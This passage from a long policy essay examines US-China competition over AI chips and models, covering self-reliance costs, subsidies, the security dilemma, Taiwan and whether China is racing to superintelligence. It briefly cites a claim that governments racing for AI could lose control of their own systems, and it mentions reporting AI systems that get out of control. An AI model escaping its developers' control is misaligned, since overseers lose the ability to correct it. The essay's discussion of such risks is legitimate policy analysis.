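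The Soviet Union was largely shut out of this system, and its industry had to make almost all its key components within the Eastern bloc. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) cite a count showing that new alliances between companies in information technology and biotechnology rose from fewer than 7 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. By many estimates, more than 90 percent of the 1980s alliances linked companies in Western Europe, Japan and North America. The alliances were concentrated in industries that also supply the military, such as microelectronics, computers and aerospace.

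Soviet leaders knew they were falling behind. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, recalled a plan to catch up in microelectronics as the country once had in nuclear weapons, with new research centres, the best scientists and a lot of money. By then the economy was too weak to support such an effort. Mikhail Gorbachev first tried to pass ideas from the weapons industry to civilian factories, but found that the weapons industry had succeeded largely by taking resources from the rest of the economy. In 1987 his government legalised foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s. Valery Boldin, a hard-line conservative in the leadership, later said "We stewed in our own juices", blaming the electronics gap partly on isolation.

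It is hard to say how much of the damage came from isolation. Central planning gave Soviet factory managers little reason to improve their products, and the armed forces took an estimated 15 to 20 percent of GDP. Soviet chipmakers might have done badly even with foreign partners.

### Why copying takes so long

A country outside these networks could try to copy what others have invented. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that weapons have become too complex for this to work quickly. They compare Imperial Germany's attempt to rival British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters.

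*Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, an interview by Gady (2019), explains that stolen designs leave out much of what a manufacturer needs to know, because that knowledge is spread across the unwritten experience of many engineers and workers. Tiny flaws, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong width, can also be disastrous. Mauro Gilli, one of those interviewed, said that China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had invested more than $20 billion in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. He thought money and political will could do little to speed up the process.

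By 2021 China was flying its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. The Chinese engines were an improved version of an older domestic design, and the more advanced engine took longer. This fits the Gillis' view that catching up is slow but possible. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments impose export controls because technical barriers alone are too low to stop the technology from spreading.

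The Gillis' argument applies better to the lithography machines used to make AI chips than to AI models. Like jet engines, these machines have thousands of precise parts and depend on decades of accumulated experience. Models are easier to imitate because researchers publish many of their methods and a laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers.

The argument also gives Beijing a reason to start early. If engineers learn to make a difficult product only by making it, a country that always imports the best version never acquires the skill. Andrea Gilli added that such experience disappears quickly without use. A government that expects to need its own chipmaking machines in 2035 therefore has to start paying for inferior ones well before then.

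### How China differs from the Soviet Union

China has a much better chance than the Soviet Union of supporting its own specialist companies. It buys close to a third of the world's chips, mostly for phones, cars and other civilian products, so a Chinese toolmaker can find many customers at home. In a 2019 report for CNAS, Allen attributed the Soviet failure in chips to military priorities and lack of scale. He also thought Soviet scientists had used too much of their talent to make up for the faults of their economic system, while China's policy of encouraging entrepreneurs had made its companies much better at using foreign technology. Chinese companies also have to compete with foreign ones for customers abroad, which Soviet electronics factories rarely did.

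But Allen's evidence partly supports Brooks, because China had built much of its strength in AI through foreign connections. A Tsinghua University study found that more than half of Chinese AI papers had foreign co-authors. DJI developed all its flight software at an office in Palo Alto, California. The Chinese company SenseTime built its own framework for writing AI programs, Parrots, but had little success getting others to use it. More than two years after its announcement, none of the Chinese computer scientists Allen met outside the company had heard of it. Even a domestic substitute that works well can lack outside users to find its faults and write tools for it.

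A stronger reply to Brooks is that China can't count on the access that makes global production attractive. Caverley (2007) argues in *United States Hegemony and the New Economics of Defense* that Washington encourages the globalisation of arms production because it extends American influence. The large contractors that assemble finished weapons depend heavily on the American market, which helps Washington decide who gets the weapons. Britain or Japan can accept that arrangement in return for better equipment, but China would be giving its most likely opponent a say in what the PLA can buy.

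Brooks is probably right that a fully self-sufficient China would have worse technology than a China with free access to the world's suppliers, but Washington has not offered free access to the best chips since 2022. Replacing a good foreign part weakens the PLA only if that part would have kept arriving. Beijing can also keep buying the many foreign inputs that nobody is threatening to withhold, as Xi says he wants to do. The cost is likely to rise steeply if officials replace those too, since each product needs its own engineers and factories and may have few Chinese buyers.

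### What the state spends

International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate in *Industrial Policy in China* that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries cost China about 4 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $700 billion. They based the estimate on listed companies' accounts and the land registry. The total is more than twice what the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates China spends on its armed forces.

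The figure overstates the cost of technological autonomy in two ways. It covers every favoured industry, including those whose supplies no foreign government could cut off. Much of the money also stays in the economy, because a subsidy moves it from the state to a company. The economy loses when subsidies draw workers and capital away from more productive uses. Garcia-Macia and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that this reduces total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2 percent. China's economy grew by 5 percent in 2025, so a one-time loss of that size equals about three months of growth.

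The loss may recur. In its annual review of the economy, *People's Republic of China* (2026), the IMF blamed state-led investment and "unwarranted" industrial policy for weaker productivity, financial risks and excess supply in some industries. Its staff recommended cutting state support for industry by about 2 percent of GDP over the medium term. According to The Edge Singapore, China disputed the staff's estimates of how large and wasteful the policies were. The IMF acknowledged that international comparisons are difficult but noted that state aid in the European Union was about 1.5 percent of GDP in 2022.

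Some industrial policy may even help the economy. VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* describes a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues of Chinese companies between 2009 and 2020, which found that cheap credit for selected industries could raise productivity. China's financial system already failed to send capital to its most productive uses, so a policy that moved capital towards neglected industries could correct some of that misallocation. This finding about credit doesn't show that subsidies for chip factories had the same effect.

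China's chip industry has received unusually generous support. Borst reports in *The Economic Costs of China's Self-Reliance Drive* that subsidies equalled 10 percent of chip companies' revenue in 2023, more than double the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tsinghua Unigroup, a large chip company, received tens of billions of yuan from the China Development Bank and state funds before going bankrupt. In 2022 the authorities detained its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, and the head of the national chip fund that had invested in it. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

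The Wuhan company HSMC announced a 128 billion yuan chip factory and collapsed before production began. The same system also produced YMTC, a memory manufacturer that began as part of Tsinghua Unigroup and went on to compete with leading foreign companies. A venture capitalist would expect many failures for each such success. But the state is worse at judging when to stop, because local officials want a chip factory in their city and may have changed jobs by the time it fails.

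Xi has acknowledged some of this waste. In his July 2026 speech to the academies, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, he said that wasted research funds and inefficient, duplicated investment persisted "to varying degrees", though he praised the growth of research spending to 2.8 percent of GDP in 2025, above the OECD average for the first time. He complained that too few discoveries reached the market and warned regions not to chase the same fashionable industries. He also wanted severe punishment for officials and researchers who profited corruptly from research budgets, project applications or equipment purchases.

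Xi gave no estimate of the losses and was talking about research in general, so we can't tell from the speech how much of the chip money was lost. But it shows that waste concerns China's top leadership as well as foreign critics. His remedy was to keep increasing the funding and manage it better.

### Lost customers abroad

Subsidies can also drive away Chinese companies' foreign customers. Borst describes how state support helped Huawei become the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment but also made foreign governments suspicious of it. The United States, Britain and several other European countries restricted its equipment. Huawei's overseas revenue fell sharply in 2019 and had not recovered by 2024. American sanctions and the loss of foreign chips presumably explain some of that fall, so not all of it can be attributed to subsidies.

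Electric cars are a clearer example, because Chinese manufacturers can make far more of them than Chinese drivers will buy. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent, some models face tariffs of 45 percent in the European Union, and Turkey imposed a 40 percent tariff on Chinese car imports. A policy meant to free China from foreign suppliers can leave its factories more dependent on foreign customers, whose governments can also apply pressure.

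### Why Beijing turned away chips it could buy

In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China. The next month Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid it, especially for government work. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

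Beijing was less consistent about the more powerful H200. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officials had been told to keep the chip out, then later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. Officials seem to have wanted some of the best foreign chips for the laboratories that most needed them, while steering other buyers to Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

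Beijing had several reasons to refuse chips that Washington was willing to sell. The supply was unreliable, as Washington's reversals over the H20 had shown, and Chinese chipmakers needed customers to improve. The sacrifice also seemed small at first. The *Financial Times* reported that by September 2025 regulators had concluded that Chinese processors matched the ones Nvidia could legally sell in China. That conclusion would be much harder to defend for the H200.

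The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a television interview that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". This was close to the dependence Xi had warned about since 2018. The *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting and that regulators then moved to discourage purchases of the H20 chip. Officials were already worried about back doors in the chip, so the insult may only have hastened a decision they were likely to make anyway.

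Chinese AI companies have good reason not to criticise Beijing's autonomy policy openly, and most accounts of the problems it causes them come from unnamed people. According to the *Financial Times*, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after the success of its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model on them, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. These problems helped delay the model's release, which had been planned for May.

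Domestic chips also use more electricity. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more power than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same amount of text. After ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent complained about the cost, some local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which shifted some of the cost to the public.

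Research that never happens is harder to measure. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote far more to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. American export controls probably caused most of the shortage of computing power. Beijing's limits on chip purchases made it worse only to the extent that companies could otherwise have bought more chips legally.

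### Autonomy as insurance

China's extra spending on domestic chips works much like insurance. Every year China funds subsidies, pays higher electricity bills and accepts weaker AI models, and the main benefit comes if foreign supplies stop. Speakers on ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod* apply the same idea to American industry, describing spending on spare factories and skilled staff that the United States would need only in wartime.

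Suppose a cut-off would cost an unprepared country 200. A stockpile costs 2 a year and reduces the loss to 120. A domestic industry costs 10 a year and reduces the loss to 50. The table shows each option's yearly cost plus the average yearly loss from cut-offs.

| Chance of a cut-off each year | No preparation | Stockpile | Domestic industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 4 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 8 percent | 16 | 11.6 | 14 |
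| 15 percent | 30 | 20 | 17.5 |

If the chance of a cut-off is 2 percent a year, the country does best to take the risk. At 8 percent, a domestic industry is better than doing nothing, but a stockpile is better still. The industry becomes the cheapest choice only above about 11 percent. Someone who compares autonomy only with doing nothing will therefore approve too much of it.

The chance of a cutoff is clearly high for advanced AI chips, given Washington's record since 2022. Stockpiled AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, which makes a domestic industry more attractive than the table suggests. The case is much weaker for products that many friendly or neutral countries sell, so a single national drive for self-reliance can be good value for chips but waste money on other products.

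There are two other reasons to pay more than the table implies. A government may reasonably spend extra to avoid a loss that could decide a war, just as a family insures its house even though the insurer expects a profit. Preparation can also be useful when no cut-off happens, because foreign governments gain less by threatening a country that could cope with one. A private company buying chips earns nothing from that stronger bargaining position, so it will tend to prepare too little unless the state pays or orders it to do more.

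The protection is still narrow, because it covers only the supply of chips. In their book *Command of Commerce*, described in Dartmouth's *How Undergraduate Research Reframed the U.S.–China Power Balance* (2025), Brooks and Ben Vagle argue that a broad economic cut-off during a conflict would hurt China significantly more than the United States.

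## Is the contest over AI a security dilemma?

As China becomes harder to coerce, the United States loses some of its power to restrain it, and may respond in ways that leave both countries less safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. The contest over AI partly fits the description, because each government has reason to fear measures that the other considers defensive. But the two governments also want incompatible things, above all in Taiwan, and that conflict would remain even if they understood each other perfectly.

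John Herz, a German-born American scholar, set out the idea in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them have to worry that others will attack or dominate them, so each seeks more power to protect itself. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which starts a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can rarely protect themselves without alarming other states, whereas a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its imports coming, but the same navy could raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies.

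Jervis says the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The other is whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Combining the two gives four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
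|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive measures look alike** | Most dangerous: even states that want only safety act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but all can be fairly safe |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; an aggressor's weapons give warning | Safest |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous situation, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage, when trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Governments' beliefs about a technology can therefore matter as much as what it can do.

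### When is restraint worth the risk?

Two governments that would both prefer restraint can end up racing to develop military AI, as in this invented example. Each government chooses either to hold back or to race, and each number is the value of an outcome to the government making the choice.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

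Both governments do best if both hold back. But a government that holds back alone gets the worst outcome, so its choice depends on how far it trusts the other.

Let *p* be the chance that the other government holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than 50 percent.

If being left behind would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, then holding back is worth 6*p* − 2. It is the better choice only if the other government is more than 80 percent likely to hold back too. A government that is 70 percent sure of its rival's restraint would therefore hold back in the first case and race in the second, even though it has become no more ambitious.

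People on both sides can easily imagine such a disaster. Jervis quotes American supporters of the hydrogen bomb, who warned that if the Soviet Union got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". In 2022 SCSP, an American technology policy group, warned that losing the technology contest with China would leave the United States with a smaller industrial base and a weaker military position. Triolo describes an American argument that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could force its rival into submission or even a change of regime, which would be among the worst possible outcomes for the Chinese Communist Party.

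The race itself may also be a disaster. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that governments in a hurry would neglect safety and could lose control of their own AI. If both governments accepted this and rated racing together at 0 instead of 2, the confidence they needed to hold back would fall from 80 percent to 67 percent.

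But trust helps only if a government prefers mutual restraint to being ahead. If racing alone were worth 5, more than mutual restraint, a government would do better to race in a single round, no matter how sure it was that its rival would hold back. Reassurance wouldn't change that, because the government's motive would be ambition.

The example also assumes that mutual restraint is equally attractive to both sides. Freezing AI development now would leave China with far less computing power than the United States. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study that attributes the refusal to Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. Beijing could object to an AI freeze for the same reason.

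Governments can also overlook restraint. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan similarly declares it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

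### Why defence looks like attack

AI chips and models are dual-use, so it is hard to tell from outside what a government wants them for. A Chinese chip factory that protects hospitals and phone companies from an embargo could also keep making processors for drones during a war over Taiwan. American military planners have to prepare for such a war even if Chinese officials are mostly thinking about an embargo. Similarly, American controls that deny chips to the PLA also deny them to Chinese hospitals and universities, so Beijing can't easily tell a limited military measure from an attempt to hold back the whole country.

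Statements by both governments have added to the suspicion. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech on technology. He said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In fundamental technologies such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

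He also praised the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, saying they had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment and had shown that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for penalizing adversaries. In a speech the following April, he described the aim more modestly. He said the controls on China were not a "technology blockade" but were aimed at "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily.

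The two speeches are hard to reconcile from Beijing's point of view. Unlike denying the PLA certain chips, keeping the largest possible lead is a policy with no limit. The larger the lead Washington needs to feel safe, the further behind China has to stay. In March 2023 Xi told political advisers from the business world that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

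Washington's later actions gave him more reason to think so. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that the United States was preparing to make dozens of countries choose between China's framework for cooperation on AI and the American-led one. The need to keep chips from the PLA does not easily explain that demand. A month earlier, Xi had warned in Shanghai against creating "new historical injustices" in the age of AI.

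Xi presents China's policy as defensive too, since he wants other countries' dependence on China to deter them from cutting off its supplies. Foreigners who already depend on China have little reason to be reassured by that. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, describes China's aim as making the world dependent on it while becoming independent of everyone else. He likewise wants the United States and its allies to control important inputs and gain "durable leverage", but he recommends diversifying suppliers with allies and rejects self-sufficiency as a goal.

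Sullivan also writes that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms". The claim overstates how easily the PLA can use private companies. It also makes the dilemma worse, because an American official who believes it has to treat every Chinese advance in chips as a military one. Triolo goes too far the other way when he plays down military-civil fusion as something all countries do. Most armed forces buy civilian technology, but most governments lack China's legal powers over companies.

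Jervis uses an example from 1949 to show how a government that is sure of its own good intentions can mistake another's fear for proof of guilt. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the new NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Washington could make the same mistake about Chinese protests against the chip controls, and Beijing could make it about American alarm at Chinese self-reliance.

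Jervis's other variable, whether attack has the advantage, is clearer for economic pressure than for war. Washington can write an export rule in months, while China needs years and enormous sums to replace the chips it blocks. Losing Chinese customers also costs American companies money, but less. China had a similar advantage when it restricted rare earths in 2025. Each government is also tempted to use such leverage before it fades. In *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, Ratner (2026), a former Pentagon official, complains that Beijing spent years working out how to put pressure on Washington, while Washington was not ready to exploit the anxieties of China's leaders. If American officials act on his complaint, Beijing will have another reason to want autonomy.

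Nobody knows whether military AI gives the advantage to attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so remove the opponent's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this. AI is also harder to count than ships or missiles, so two governments may each believe they are ahead. The contest therefore belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where defence and attack look alike, but its place in that row is uncertain.

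### Autonomy and the threat of sanctions

Dependence on foreign suppliers gives a government a reason to behave well towards them. Jervis writes that a state that would lose little if cooperation broke down leaves others with "few hostages for its good behavior". If China could make all the chips it needed, the United States could no longer threaten to cut off chips to deter it from attacking Taiwan. Washington would have to rely more on other sanctions or on military force, and a military build-up would frighten Beijing.

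Jervis distinguishes between two easily confused kinds of safety. The first is a state's ability to survive if others cheat it or attack without warning, and the second is its ability to do without their cooperation permanently. He argues that everyone is best off when states are safe from sudden harm but would still suffer badly in the long run if relations collapsed.

If China could make its own chips, it could be close to that situation. It could survive a chip embargo but would still need foreign customers and oil, so it would lose one restraint while larger ones remained. An attempt to protect the whole economy from sanctions would be more worrying, because it would remove many restraints at once.

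The American controls have also weakened this restraint, because Washington can't deter an invasion by threatening to withhold chips that it already withholds. It can still threaten to cut off what it allows, such as H200 chips, some chip-design software and parts for older machines, but each new restriction leaves it with less to cut off.

Autonomy might even make China less dangerous. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a government that can survive a first strike has less reason to fire in a panic. Jervis adds that a country that can't supply itself may try to control resources abroad, as Japan did before the Second World War. The United States was fairly self-sufficient for most of its history, and he thinks this helped it to be secure without menacing others. But he warns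 that a state can use its new protection as a shield while harming others. Whether Chinese autonomy would calm the contest therefore depends on what Beijing wants.

### Do the two governments mainly want safety?

A security dilemma explains a conflict only to the extent that both sides mainly want safety. Charles Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls this the basis of the "spiral model", in which states "seeking only security" still become rivals. The competing explanation is that Washington and Beijing understand each other well enough but have conflicting aims.

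Taiwan is the strongest evidence for a conflict of aims. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Washington sells Taiwan weapons and opposes any attempt to change the island's status by force. Promises about American intentions might reassure a China that only feared attack, but they would not satisfy one determined to rule Taiwan.

Chip factories don't show which of these motives matters more, because they would help China survive a blockade whether or not China had started the war. Jervis makes a similar point about Germany in 1914. Historians have long argued over whether Germany wanted to become a world power or to protect a weakening ally. He thinks the question is partly misleading, because leaders who believed that attacking gave them an advantage saw war as the best way to do either.

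Both governments also want more from technology than security. Xi wants China to lead in science as well as protect its supplies. The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance", and Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record. Some American commentators want less. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that the United States doesn't have to be the undisputed leader but "cannot be a clear laggard". A government with that aim could accept mutual restraint if it trusted its rival, but one that wanted dominance would have to give up some of its ambition.

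A government's response to concessions can be a clue to its motives. Beijing's cool response when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China could mean that it wants autonomy whatever the United States does. But a government that feared being cut off might have responded the same way, because Trump or his successor could stop the sales again. Jervis considers this fear a basic obstacle to cooperation, since leaders can't bind their successors.

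The trade truce of October 2025 is also ambiguous evidence. It shows that both governments preferred a pause to a complete breakdown, but even enemies with incompatible aims may prefer that.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, explains why better evidence of a state's motives may be slow to appear. He argues that a state can reveal peaceful motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. AI chips don't meet the first condition because they serve both offence and defence, so a government that gave them up to prove its good faith would also weaken its defences.

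Misjudging whether the contest is a security dilemma would be dangerous either way. In the 1930s the British treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because they believed needless fear had helped cause the First World War. The opposite mistake is to treat an insecure government as an aggressor, which can produce an arms race that nobody wanted.

The contest over AI is probably partly a security dilemma and partly a result of the conflict over Taiwan. That conflict gives each government a good reason to plan for the worst, and the security dilemma helps explain why the plans have spread so far beyond Taiwan. Washington would probably worry less about chips in Chinese data centres if there were no conflict over Taiwan. Even so, a government that understood the contest accurately would gain little by restricting goods that hardly affect a war.

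### Could lost trade lead to war?

Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that whether heavy trade keeps countries at peace depends on their expectations of future trade. A dependent country has a strong reason to avoid war while it believes that trade will continue, because it would lose so much by fighting. If it comes to believe that others will cut it off, it foresees a long decline and may decide to fight while it is still strong.

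Japan in 1941 is one of his main examples. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July and in effect stopped the sales. With their stocks running down, Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Jervis also mentions Japan to show how little trade does to prevent war, since the United States had been its most important trading partner.

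According to Copeland's theory, China would be most dangerous while it still needed foreign technology but no longer expected to get it. China is roughly in that position now with advanced AI chips. Under the theory, full autonomy would remove this danger because China would no longer need foreign technology, but autonomy is years away, and American controls on chipmaking tools are designed to delay it.

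However, the comparison with Japan is weak in two respects. Without oil, Japan's navy would have stopped moving, while China's economy has kept growing without free access to the best AI chips. An invader can pump oil from a captured field, but it could hardly run a captured TSMC factory without Dutch machines, foreign chemicals and the cooperation of Taiwanese engineers. Copeland's argument is more worrying if China comes to expect a much broader cut-off that includes oil and export markets.

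The embargo may have determined when Japan attacked, but Japanese expansion helped cause the embargo. Japan had been conquering China for years before 1941, and the United States froze Japanese assets after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Similarly, if Beijing's plans for Taiwan lead to both sanctions and war, observers may blame the sanctions too much for the war.

### Do Taiwan's chip factories protect it?

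Some people believe Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield". They argue that China wouldn't want to destroy factories it needs, and that the United States would defend the island because it needs them too. If so, technological autonomy could make an attack more likely. If both countries made more of their own chips, China would lose less if the factories were destroyed, and the United States would have less reason to fight for Taiwan. One purpose of the $52 billion US CHIPS Act of 2022 was to reduce reliance on foreign chips.

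China's reliance on Taiwanese chips may already do less to deter it from attacking Taiwan. Huawei has had less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's factories since American rules cut it off from TSMC. But other Chinese companies still buy Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and factories, and would suffer badly.

In 2021, two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chip factories if China invaded. They assumed that the factories mattered to Beijing. The threat would have some force while China needed the chips but much less once it had its own.

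The main objection to the idea of a shield is that Beijing's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips. Communist leaders have wanted the island since 1949, decades before TSMC existed, and they would give much more weight to the chance of military defeat, the response of the United States and the survival of the party. If losing Taiwanese chips made up a tenth of the harm a war would do to China, complete autonomy would remove only that tenth. That could change a decision that was already close, but it is unlikely to make Beijing want to invade.

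AI adds a different danger, because the chips that run American AI also come largely from Taiwan. If China had its own supply, a blockade of the island would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. Beijing might find a blockade attractive if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from overtaking them, and they think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

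They also give reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. A blockade wouldn't switch off the chips already running in American data centres, so it might come too late to close the gap.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

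People who fear a decisive American or Chinese lead assume that both countries are racing for one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper he circulated in 2025. As quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues in one passage that the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, is mainly between American companies.

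Many of those who promote the story of an AI race benefit from it. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks companies and politicians use the race to argue against safety rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's claim that copyright rules would harm America's chances against China. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that talk of an arms race makes developers look like strategic assets.

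Such exaggeration has precedents. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists who built the first atomic bomb later believed they had rushed because of inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. The paper also finds evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past.

But a company can profit from a true warning. OpenAI's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims about China, which requires examining how China behaves.

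Much of that behaviour supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The Politburo's published discussion of AI in 2025 dealt mostly with economic uses. Beijing has also steered companies away from American chips, which a government in a hurry to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also see less secrecy and control than in the nuclear arms race, and conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

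Some evidence points the other way. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said superintelligence was his company's ultimate goal, and NBC News reported the next month that such talk was starting to spread in China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders, for security reasons, to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing also made exceptions for some H200 buyers, which suggests that it wanted a few laboratories to have the best chips available.

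None of this shows a state programme to reach superintelligence first. Wu was speaking for a company that sells computing power, and a government can restrict its scientists' travel just to protect trade secrets. But Beijing would probably keep such a programme secret, at least at first. The public evidence suggests that a Chinese sprint to superintelligence is unlikely at present, but it is a much weaker guide to the next few years.

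China can also compete hard without aiming at superintelligence. Sullivan writes that the United States and China have been running different races, and that in China's, the country tries to turn technology into production and control of important supplies. This describes Chinese policy better than a sprint to superintelligence does, and it still gives Washington reason to worry. Hatz's review of 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses, though they accept that there could be one in military AI.

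If American officials underestimate the chance that China will hold back, their mistake could become self-fulfilling. Suppose being left behind is worth −2, as in the second version of the example, and China is 85 percent likely to hold back. The United States should then hold back too. But if its officials put the chance at 60 percent, they will race, and Beijing will have a good reason to start racing as well.

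## Can the two governments limit the danger while each seeks autonomy?

The United States and China could make a war or a serious AI accident less likely without either giving up its own chips and models. They are most likely to keep to narrow steps, such as leaving nuclear decisions to people and warning each other when an AI system gets out of control. A limit on AI capabilities would address more of the danger, but each government would struggle to check that the other was obeying it, especially once China makes most of its own chips. By early December 2026 they had started talks on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, but had announced no limits on what either may build.

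### Warnings and weapons in 2018

Chinese officials were warning about an AI arms race years before these talks. In July 2018 Fu Ying, then vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's parliament, told a conference that countries should "cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". Allen's 2019 report for CNAS describes what other officials told him in private. One feared that governments would attack more readily if they risked machines instead of soldiers. Others thought armed forces without agreed rules might misread each other's AI and escalate by mistake. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank favoured something like arms control for military robots and AI in cybersecurity, but expected it to be unusually difficult because AI was cheap, spread easily and was hard to monitor.

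China still continued to develop military AI. That October Zeng Yi, a senior executive at one of its largest defence companies, told a military forum that future battlefields would have "no people fighting". He predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology had just opened two research centres for AI and unmanned systems, with more than 200 researchers in total. Ziyan, a Chinese manufacturer, sold the United Arab Emirates a small armed drone that it advertised as capable of autonomous precision strikes.

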